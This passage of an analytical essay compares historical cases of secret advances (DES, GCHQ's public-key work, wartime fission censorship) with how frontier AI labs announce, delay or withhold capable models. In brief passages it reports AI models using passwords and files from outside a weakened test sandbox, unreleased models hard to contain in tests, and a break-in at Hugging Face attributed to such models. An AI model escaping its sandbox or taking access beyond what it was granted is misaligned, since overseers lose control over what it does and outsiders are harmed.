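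IBM's team had known since at least 1974 about an attack now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed DES to resist it. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages, where the two messages in each pair differ in a chosen way. DES combines the same secret key with both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. The attacker can then predict, with some probability, how that difference will change in each of the cipher's 16 rounds of scrambling. When a pair comes out with the predicted difference, the attacker can deduce parts of the key.

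IBM kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The attack worked against many ciphers, and explaining the design of DES would have revealed the attack to other countries. Coppersmith gives national security as the reason, so the case is weak evidence about commercial secrecy. An AI lab whose model finds a weakness in a widely used cipher faces a similar choice about whether to disclose it.

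Outsiders noticed that IBM had not explained its design. Many suspected that the company was hiding a "trap door", a deliberate weakness that would let someone who knew about it read the messages, when IBM was actually hiding a strength.

Academics rediscovered the attack between 1988 and 1990. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a Japanese cipher in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1990) then used it to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds. Their later attack on the full 16 rounds required the target to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

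Coppersmith admitted to strong opinions about DES, and he was writing 20 years after the event. But the cipher's substitution tables, which IBM published in the 1970s, support his account. They resist the attack much better than random tables would, which is hard to explain unless the designers knew about it.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need because anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, and only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. It now protects online shopping and banking.

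Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British government's signals intelligence agency, were the first to discover public-key cryptography. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, a GCHQ paper by Malcolm Williamson, cites a January 1970 report by James Ellis on whether such a system was possible and a November 1973 note by Clifford Cocks. Cocks's method was essentially the one that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman later published as RSA. Williamson described another method in 1974.

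GCHQ kept all this secret for reasons of national security, but in June 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, presented the general idea at a conference. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that July that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make it work. A month later they had a method based on the same mathematics as Williamson's. In October, an NSA official recorded that the technique was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

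GCHQ did not disclose its part for another 21 years, although some outsiders must have heard about it. Diffie persuaded Ellis to meet him in 1982 and suddenly asked how he had invented the technique. Ellis replied, "That is what you did. Who said I did?"

On 16 December 1997, three weeks after Ellis died, GCHQ put the first of six papers online without warning. A spokesman told The New York Times that this was part of a wider government drive for openness. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* said the papers showed a striking parallel with academic work "if authentic and complete". The NSA's 1976 memorandum mentions Williamson's 1974 paper, which makes forgery very unlikely. GCHQ was still only considering practical uses in late 1977, so for most of the time before the public rediscovery it was hiding a workable method rather than a system in use.

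### How silence gave away the atomic bomb projects

In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues outside the dictatorships to stop publishing results on uranium fission, because he feared that Germany would use them to build a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard nearly succeeded. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University agreed to delay its papers, and leading British physicists supported the plan.

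Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the agreement. It doubted that everyone would comply, and it might struggle to raise money if rivals published first. It had also read a news release that wrongly suggested Americans had already announced the main result. The group published in April, and its paper helped prompt official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

American physicists finally began censoring their own work in mid-1940, as German troops were defeating France. A committee with no government members read papers on fission and held back the sensitive ones. Fermi had meanwhile agreed not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured this incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

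The censorship hid the results but left a gap in the journals. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked for new research on fission and, according to the Linda Hall Library, found that nothing had appeared from Britain, the United States or Germany for two years. He concluded that all three must be working on a bomb. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* recounts that he wrote about his suspicions to senior scientists, officials and Stalin in 1941 and 1942.

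Spies probably did more than Flyorov's letters to start the Soviet bomb programme. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's growing interest to secret reports on British and American work. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, date the first such reports to autumn 1941, and the order to resume uranium research to 28 September 1942. They describe the decision as based on scientists' opinions "supported by intelligence", even though they work at the institute that grew out of the Soviet project and might be expected to favour the physicists.

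Flyorov correctly inferred from the lack of fission papers in journals that secret programmes existed, but he could not tell from this how far they had got. No reactor was running anywhere when he wrote to Stalin in 1942. Germany's programme looked the same from outside as America's, though it began to stall that year.

He also noticed the lack of papers only because physicists had published freely until then. ASEA had kept its diamond project secret from the start, so there were no earlier papers for anyone to miss. An AI lab that used to publish its research is more like the fission physicists in this respect, although it might also stop publishing for more ordinary reasons.

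### How long the secrets lasted

Outsiders can learn that an advance is possible before they learn that a particular organisation already has it in secret. The gap was short for ASEA and very long for GCHQ.

| Who kept the secret | Had the advance | Others made it public | Its own part came out | Lag until the advance was public | Lag until its own part was public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEA (firm) | February 1953 | February 1955 | April 1955 | 2 years | 2 years 2 months |
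| IBM (firm, after talks with the NSA) | By 1974 | 1990 | May 1994 | About 16 years | About 20 years |
| GCHQ (government) | November 1973 | 1976 | December 1997 | About 3 years | 24 years |

The GCHQ figures count from Cocks's method. Counting from Ellis's report would add almost four years to both lags.

These cases show that a small group can keep a major advance secret for years. Coppersmith names ten developers of DES, who worked at two sites with several consultants, and the attack stayed out of the open literature for well over a decade. A frontier AI lab might find secrecy harder if hundreds of its staff use a model every day.

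The secrets also ended in different ways. A rival's announcement forced ASEA to disclose its secret. IBM had little reason to keep hiding the attack it knew about once academics had published it. GCHQ stayed silent until government policy changed, long after the technique had become public. Spies revealed the American bomb project to the Soviet government but not to the public.

The table cannot show how common such secrets are. It omits secrets that never came out and the longest lags, which have not ended yet. It also omits most short delays, because they seldom interest historians. GE waited about two months to announce its diamonds, a delay included only because ASEA's was so much longer. Even a real first can end up in a footnote, as Union Carbide's did. An average of the three lags would therefore be meaningless.

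The cases people remember also tend to involve governments and codebreaking. Of the three, only ASEA's had a purely commercial motive, and ASEA's role became public after the shortest delay.

Claims of secret advances may also be false, since anyone can say afterwards that they were first. Evans describes several people who claimed to have made diamonds before ASEA. James Hannay made his claim in 1879, but later tests found that his diamonds were natural. In the 1930s, J. Willard Hershey and his students thought they had made dozens, but a gem laboratory tested five and identified two as natural diamonds, one as probably natural and two as quartz. ASEA's case is much stronger because a university tested its crystals at the time.

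### Rediscovery by close competitors

In all three cases in the table, someone else found the advance without help from the organisation hiding it. This should happen sooner when more people are looking. Suppose one rival would need two years on average to repeat an advance, with the same chance of success every month. With four such rivals working independently, the first would succeed after about six months on average.

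Real competitors are not independent, because they read the same papers and hire from the same places. They can therefore all get stuck on the same problem, but they can also reach a result at almost the same time. In March 1939, the groups in Paris and at Columbia found within weeks of each other that fission releases neutrons, though they were the only two groups doing that kind of experiment.

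The leading organisation may not know how close its rivals are. Less than four years before GE succeeded, ASEA thought it had no competitors, and Ellis underestimated Diffie and Hellman a month before they found their method. A lab's estimate of its lead is therefore poor evidence of how long its secrets will last.

An AI advance should be harder to conceal for long if its developer has several close competitors, but only if one of them is willing to announce it. GE wanted credit for its diamonds, and the academics who rediscovered the cryptographic methods could advance their careers by publishing. But the NSA knew about both methods and also kept them secret. If only other labs with the same reasons for silence can repeat an AI advance, several of them could have it before the public hears of it.

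Rediscovery also shows the public only what the follower has achieved. GE's announcement in 1955 revealed roughly what ASEA could do in 1953, but not what ASEA had learned since. If a leading AI lab stayed a year ahead and disclosed each advance only when a rival caught up, the public would always be about a year behind.

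## What frontier AI labs have disclosed, delayed and withheld

In the cases that have become public, outsiders learned of frontier AI labs' advances within about ten months, much sooner than they learned of GCHQ's or IBM's. Since mid-2025, labs have usually announced their most striking results within days or weeks but kept the models that produced them in-house for much longer.

### Dates of eight advances

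The table measures two lags, both starting from the earliest evidence that the lab had the capability. The first ends with the announcement, and the second ends when the public could use the model or another of roughly similar ability. For the last three advances, the public still had no such access on 24 November 2026, when the news site Axios described the models as unreleased.

| Advance | Earliest evidence | Announcement | Public access, or a comparable public model | Lag to announcement | Lag to access |
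|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | About 7 months | About 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | November 2023 | September 2024 | September 2024 | About 10 months | About 10 months |
| Mathematical olympiad gold (OpenAI) | 15–19 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | November 2025 (comparable) | At most 4 days | About 4 months |
| Unit distance disproof (OpenAI) | Early May 2026 | 20 May 2026 | By 3 September 2026 (comparable) | About 2 weeks | At most 4 months |
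| Ten mathematical results (OpenAI) | Before 1 August 2026 | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Unknown | More than a month |
| Navier–Stokes proof (OpenAI) | 5 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | None by 24 November | 3 days | More than 11 weeks |
| 722 mathematical manuscripts (OpenAI) | Late August to 6 October 2026 | 6 October 2026 | None by 24 November | At most about 6 weeks | More than 7 weeks |
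| Riemann hypothesis proof (Anthropic) | 15 or 16 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | None by 24 November | 4 or 5 days | More than a week |

The announcement dates are firm, but most of the starting dates are not. The seven months for GPT-4 come from *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The post counts from the end of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. OpenAI spent much of the time after that on further training and safety tests, so it was not holding back a finished product. Some people also used GPT-4 before it was announced, because the chatbot that Microsoft had added to its Bing search engine in February was already running on the model, as Microsoft confirmed on launch day.

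OpenAI's o1 works through a problem at length before it answers, and was much better than earlier models in some areas. The table's ten-month figure for o1 counts from November 2023, when news of a project called Q* leaked. We can't tell from a leaked name how capable the system was at the time, so this is the weakest date in the table.

The olympiad result is easier to date because contestants sat the 2025 problems on 15 and 16 July and OpenAI announced its model's gold-medal score on the 19th. In August, AI Frontiers noted that OpenAI had just launched GPT-5 but would not release the olympiad model for months. In November, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, an open model that reached a gold-medal score on the same problems. The problems had been public for months by then, so the two models are only roughly comparable.

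OpenAI did not date the unit distance proof when announcing it, so the two-week lag is based on Scientific American's account. The second lag in that row, four months, ends with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Four months is a maximum, because an earlier public model may have been able to produce the proof. The next row is a more direct comparison, because an internal version of Astra produced the ten results and the public later got Astra itself.

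Two accounts differ on when OpenAI set its newer model to work on the prize problems. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives 28 August, whereas OpenAI told reporters the effort began on 1 September. OpenAI's date fits better with the 88 hours the proof took and with the 5 September finish in the timeline Willison quotes.

The same model wrote the October manuscripts. OpenAI gave no dates for individual results, but it had been training the model only since late August, so none of them can have gone unpublished for much more than six weeks.

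Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, published a timeline with his announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the timeline ends on 16 November with a broader version of the hypothesis. Alpöge probably had the original result by the night of Sunday 15 November, because *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that he messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that night about going public.

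Like the historical cases, the table includes only advances that eventually became public, so its lags are probably shorter than those for all advances. Six of the eight rows are about mathematics, where anyone competent can check a published result and the result seldom helps anyone do harm. The table has no row for a model that became good at running AI experiments, for instance, and there is no reason to assume a lab would announce that as quickly as a proof.

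### Public results from private models

OpenAI gave the public no official account of what GPT-4 and o1 could do before releasing them, and Microsoft did not tell Bing's early users that its chatbot ran on GPT-4. By contrast, in all six cases since July 2025, the lab published the result while the public could not use the model.

Labs have also published smaller results from unreleased models. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), from February, presents an internal model's attempts at ten research problems that specialists had set as a test. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an employee had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it improved a longstanding result about how many of the points described by the hypothesis can be shown to obey it.

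A lab's announcements can mislead people about how capable its best model is. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". At a press briefing that day, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". OpenAI later said that it had by then been running a stronger model on the prize problems for two days. On 8 September it described that model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The launch claim was fair as a comparison of models that customers could buy, but Astra was not the most capable model OpenAI had.

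This gap lasted five days, which is too short to matter much by itself. But OpenAI revealed the stronger model only because the model had solved a famous problem. If the model had failed, OpenAI would have had no proof to announce, and outsiders might have kept believing for months that Astra was the company's best model.

OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2, in the meantime. It published the model's safety document on 17 November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the larger version as a "new frontier model for your hardest projects". A week later, Axios still counted the model behind the October manuscripts as unreleased. The release of a new model therefore does not mean that the public has access to the lab's most capable one.

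A published proof shows that a model can do something at least once. To judge how dangerous or useful the ability is, outsiders also need to know how often the model succeeds, at what cost, and with how much human help. OpenAI has disclosed a good deal about cost:

- OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing for all ten August results at about $2,000, at the prices it charges for a cheaper public model.
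- The average October result took about as much computing as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription service.
- The Navier–Stokes proof cost "millions of dollars", according to OpenAI executives.

Outsiders learn more from these figures than from the proofs alone. A model that can settle longstanding problems for a few hundred dollars each could attempt thousands of them, and so could anyone who stole it. OpenAI published the October figures, along with the number of problems it had tried, after consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It disclosed most of this voluntarily and could stop doing so.

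It is harder for outsiders to judge how much humans helped, especially with the Riemann proof. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to a promising starting point and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, said the result seemed to have required his expertise, unlike other recent results. Other mathematicians could settle the question by giving the same model to less skilled people, but they do not have access to it. Early reports did not make clear that the model was unreleased. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) described it as the firm's "Claude chatbot", which a reader could easily take to be the public product.

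Alpöge also released the proof only in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. He said that a full written argument would be extremely long and that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it. The Lean code runs to millions of lines. Volunteers who maintain the language and its library confirmed that the proof was correct, but one expert told Quanta Magazine that the outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Within days, mathematicians could be sure that the hypothesis was true, but they did not understand why.

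The result was a surprise even though it was disclosed quickly. Just before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus put a proof at about 2035, and in July it had put it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many of those forecasters do not keep their numbers up to date, but he thinks they did not really expect a proof anywhere near 2026 either. The result was secret for only four or five days, which cannot explain a nine-year error. Anthropic had said in August that it was trying Claude on the problem, and most forecasters evidently did not read much into it.

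### Restricted releases

A lab can also give a model to some outsiders and not others. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to all paying users over the following days, which hardly counts as withholding it. Anthropic restricted access much more with Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

Anthropic published test results for Mythos about a month after its staff began using the model, according to Buck and Anders. At the time they wrote, the company had not released the model to the public and did not plan to. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. This arrangement is close to the "adaptation buffer" for defenders that AI Frontiers had proposed.

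The public learned what Mythos could do sooner than it had with GPT-4, but had to take much of it on trust because Anthropic chose the tests and most researchers could not repeat them. Still, publishing scores after a month's delay gives outsiders far more warning than the seven months of silence about GPT-4, and people can prepare for AI-assisted hacking without using the model.

Anthropic has since published results for later models in the line. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. As in OpenAI's announcement of Astra, the older model's bad figure helps make the new model look good.

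### The cryptography findings

Most mathematical results are safe to publish, but one that weakens encryption is not. One of OpenAI's ten August results concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems are so hard that cryptographers have used them to build new ciphers that they hope even quantum computers will not break. OpenAI found that one such problem is hard even to solve approximately, which is reassuring, and published the result with the rest.

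On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, all based on work by an internal Claude model. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The attack needs a quantum computer. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards for lattice encryption and signatures, although they expect others to improve on it. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in those standards.

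The labs have also made discoveries about encryption in use today that they have not published. That week, US officials urged organisations to move faster to newer ciphers, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency described the unpublished discoveries as separate from Anthropic's four papers.

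According to a summary on Digg of a New York Times report, the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted any further work confined to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies replied publicly on 5 December with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had already told the government about the weaknesses, which in their view pose no immediate threat to the public.

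IBM also kept quiet about an attack on ciphers after talking to the NSA, and outsiders did not learn of it for about 16 years. In 2026 the public knew almost at once that the labs had found something, but not the technical details. Knowing only that a weakness exists still helps people who run computer systems, because they can switch to newer ciphers sooner. Other researchers also learn that there is something to find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She favours careful disclosure and opposes slowing the research.

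These events are too recent for a reliable estimate of the lag between a capability appearing inside a company and the public learning of it. The companies have disclosed that they told the government, but the date when a model first found a weakness matters more for measuring the lag, and that date is not public.

### Unreleased models and the debate over internal use

The most detailed account of what labs are holding back is *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. They also said rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

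According to these sources, people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Some wanted to stop training new models. Others favoured keeping the models internal and offering outsiders narrower products built on them, for example in science or business software. Customers would see what the product did but could not explore everything the underlying model could do.

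In the replies that Axios printed, neither company denied having such models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

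The report is good evidence that unreleased models are more capable than public ones, but weak evidence of how much more capable they are. OpenAI had itself described an internal model as significantly more capable than its public one, and the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs both came from unreleased models. But the report's sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Employees who worry about safety may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter.

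Outsiders have also learned about unreleased models through accidents. Mills writes that such models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. These models affected outsiders before the public could use them, as METR had warned could happen.

### What labs publish about their research

Labs began disclosing less about their methods well before they started holding back models known for their mathematical results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave many test scores but left out the model's size, the hardware and computing used to train it, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. The report disclosed much about what the model could do but little about how OpenAI had built it. Anton and Yao's model of patents and secrecy suggests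 the same split for large inventions.

Google DeepMind, which published some of the research its competitors built on, also became more cautious about publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made researchers convince several members of staff before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on what labs leave unpublished, summarises the newspaper's report.

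Withholding a paper because it reflects badly on Gemini is closer to how drug companies hid failed trials, and it matters more to people watching for danger than withholding a method that would help competitors. The newspaper's account relies on former staff, though, and DeepMind still publishes research. Dozens of its researchers signed a paper in *Science* in October 2026, according to Quanta Magazine.

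Labs also leave some of their safety research unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work had not come out and that it should do more to share it. This was mostly work on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Other people with experience of OpenAI disagree about how freely its staff can publish:

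- Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work relevant to extreme risks does get published, but he added that he might be better than most at ignoring pushback.
- Steven Adler, who has left the company, said that he had met with pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks.
- A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution.

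If the last account is typical, outsiders would tend to hear only about the dangers that OpenAI knows how to fix. But that account comes from one person, and two Anthropic researchers described their own company differently. One said in 2023 that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially. The other said more recently that staff were generally very free to publish but had to weigh the effort of writing up their work against its value.

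According to the essay, most unpublished safety research goes unpublished for ordinary reasons such as lack of time. Many of the results are small improvements that nobody considers worth a paper. Results can go unpublished without anyone trying to hide them, as happened with the lorcainide trial.

Labs share some information with each other but not with the public. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and "capability advances unique to frontier AI". It is unclear how binding the agreement is. If the labs keep to it, a rival may hear of a dangerous new ability well before a regulator in a country with no such arrangement.

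Labs have also changed whom they name as authors on papers. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has named no human authors on its mathematical results since May 2026 and signs them as a company. Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. OpenAI explained in the case of its August papers that claiming human authorship for a proof generated by an AI system would misrepresent its origin. Signing as a company is more honest about the model's role, but outsiders can no longer tell from the names who chose the problems or prepared the manuscripts.

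*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14, and the leading American labs scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing and their models' effects on users.

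Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index rather than greater secrecy, because the researchers had added new questions and scored several companies for the first time. The index also focuses on each company's flagship public model, so a lab could score well while disclosing nothing about a stronger model that only its staff use.

### How far ahead insiders are

Buck and Anders tried to estimate how much outsiders are missing. They imagine an AI safety researcher who can either join a frontier lab or own a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn in the next few months. Their median guess is that the ball would have to show 2.5 months ahead to be as useful as the job. This was close to the median view of the lab employees Buck had asked, but he did not run a proper survey.

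The estimate covers the value of information to one well-connected person. Buck regularly hears industry rumours and talks to lab researchers, so the figure would probably be higher for a legislator or a journalist. The estimate also compares him with an ordinary technical employee, who the authors guess has closed more than half of the gap between an outside researcher and the company's chief executive.

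They think insiders' most important advantage is in safety, because labs publish little about how they train a model's character or respond to signs of misbehaviour. Knowledge of what new models can do comes second. Technical methods matter least, partly because outsiders can learn much of how the training works from open models. They list some exceptions, such as how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both knew this before DeepMind published it, and outsiders could have used it to forecast AI progress.

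An employee's inside knowledge is mainly about their own company. Someone at Anthropic learns about OpenAI's unreleased models from rumours and announcements, as outsiders do, although some labs are good at tracking rumours about each other. Insiders can also be wrong about their own products. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised the people who built it.

The 2.5 months are roughly consistent with the table, but the two measure different things. By 24 November, OpenAI had withheld access to the Navier–Stokes model for 80 days after the proof, or just over 2.5 months. Outsiders learned that the model existed three days after the proof, so they were much further behind in using it than in knowing about it.

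Buck and Anders attributed the small lead to competition, which was pushing labs to release models soon after finishing them. They doubted that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months, as it had with GPT-4. They expected the lead to shrink further in the short run. But if one lab used AI to speed up its own research and became confident that it was well ahead of its rivals, it would have less reason to release anything, and the lead could grow quickly. A two-month lead would also matter more by then, because models would improve more in two months.

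## Why AI labs hide or reveal advances

Buck and Anders thought that a lab well ahead in automating its own research would have less reason to release its models. Many AI researchers expect the same. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

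Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. When asked what labs would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, 20 gave a clear view: ten expected labs to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a more qualified answer. Someone who thought a lab would sell a weak version and keep the strong one could therefore be among the 17 but not among the ten who expected labs to keep such models internal.

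| Reason | Points towards | Transcripts that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Scarce computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Fear that others would copy or misuse the model | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for investment and revenue | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | Release | 6 |
| Customers who know how to use the model in their own fields | Release | 4 |
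| Secrets would get out anyway | Release | 3 |

These numbers measure how often people mentioned a reason, which may differ from how much weight they gave it. The sample was also small and not random. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants, and most of the rest had written papers or attended workshops on related subjects, so they may take the idea of self-improving AI more seriously than most researchers. One author alone devised the categories of reasons, and Claude, which is made by one of the labs under discussion, sorted the transcripts by what each person predicted. The reasons are therefore more useful than the percentages, and we can compare them with the conditions under which other firms chose secrecy.

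### AI that speeds up AI research

A model that helps a lab build its next model is a process innovation, and R&D managers in other industries relied on secrecy especially for processes. Of all the incentives to hide advances, the incentive to hide such a model most resembles the conditions for secrecy elsewhere. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that users, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine a released model, while a model that only staff use gets no such scrutiny. Outsiders then learn only what the company chooses to disclose. In Dye's model of disclosure, a firm can hide information by staying silent under these conditions, because nobody knows whether it has anything to report.

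The benefits could also be much greater than those of a cheaper manufacturing process. One participant told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a lab might earn more by using the model than by selling access to it, and selling access would speed up its rivals' research too.

But unlike manufacturers, AI labs sell the tool they use for research. A chemical company has no reason to tell customers about a more efficient reactor, whereas Anthropic has a reason to tell customers that Claude writes its code, because they might buy Claude to write theirs. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, by Anthropic's account, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase, and the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

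This motive is weaker for a model that the lab doesn't plan to sell, but Anthropic has disclosed one of those too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic mentioned in an August risk report. Staff used it "heavily" for coding and other work, and the company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Outsiders learned that the model existed and roughly what it was used for, but not how large the improvement was.

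### Distillation and scarce computing power

Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its outputs (distillation), much as manufacturers take apart a competitor's product to copy it. A lab whose model is easy to copy therefore has a reason to keep it in-house. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that a lab might withhold its strongest model for this reason and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

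However, a rival needs many of a model's outputs to distil it. A lab can therefore guard against distillation by refusing access, without concealing that the model exists or how well it does on tests. An announcement could still help rivals by showing them what is possible.

Scarce computing power also discourages labs from releasing a model, but it gives them no reason to keep quiet about it. A lab cannot use the same chips to serve customers and do research at the same time. Most manufacturers in the surveys did not face this choice, since a maker that sells one machine can still use another like it.

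Computing power is scarce. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A company in that position might keep an expensive model internal even if it had no interest in secrecy.

### Staff who move and talk

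Some participants doubted that labs could keep their lead secret. They mentioned employees who change jobs, leaks, espionage, a culture of boasting about capabilities, and the chance that another lab would make the same discovery independently. These conditions make secrecy harder than it was at ASEA or GCHQ. Contigiani and colleagues' study of inventors also suggests that researchers who can easily change jobs want visible achievements to show other employers.

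Leaks tend to reveal that a project exists but not how good it is, as with OpenAI's Q*. Staff who leak therefore probably lead outsiders to suspect an advance sooner, but do less to help them judge it.

A lab could limit a model to a small, trusted team, but it would then lose much of the model's benefit. It would lose less if the model could do most of the research itself. A professor in the interviews expected self-improving AI to leave companies needing fewer researchers. If so, fewer people could leak the secret, and staff may be least able to expose an advance when exposing it matters most.

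### Capital and customers

Economic theory predicts that a firm will be less secretive when it needs outside money and cannot persuade investors in private. A start-up founder in the interviews expected labs to keep releasing models because they "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show growing revenue to do it. He thought people overestimated the chance that labs would keep their models secret.

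AI labs need a lot of money, but they have been able to raise it privately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it applied to sell shares to the public, and still had $131 billion. In Bhattacharya and Ritter's model, a firm with that much cash could stay silent. But Anthropic had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, far more than its cash could cover.

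Revenue is therefore at least as important as investment. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, and it could not have earned that from models it kept to itself. But customers only need a model better than the alternatives. A lab with a large lead could satisfy them with its second-best model and keep the best one for research, though this would be harder for a lab with close competitors.

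The pressure also varies between companies. Participants thought that a lab inside a large technology company might have more freedom to keep models internal than a small company, and that Meta had a more open culture than OpenAI. One frontier lab researcher expected labs to keep selling access to their models because they know much less about other industries than their customers do. For example, a lab might make more from drug companies that use its model than from trying to develop drugs itself.

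### Fear of regulation

Seven transcripts mention government as a reason labs could not keep research-capable models to themselves. One researcher predicted that "the FBI would raid them". Others expected gradual measures, such as transparency requirements, tests, and access for government agencies. But a government with access might keep what it learned secret, so the public would not necessarily find out.

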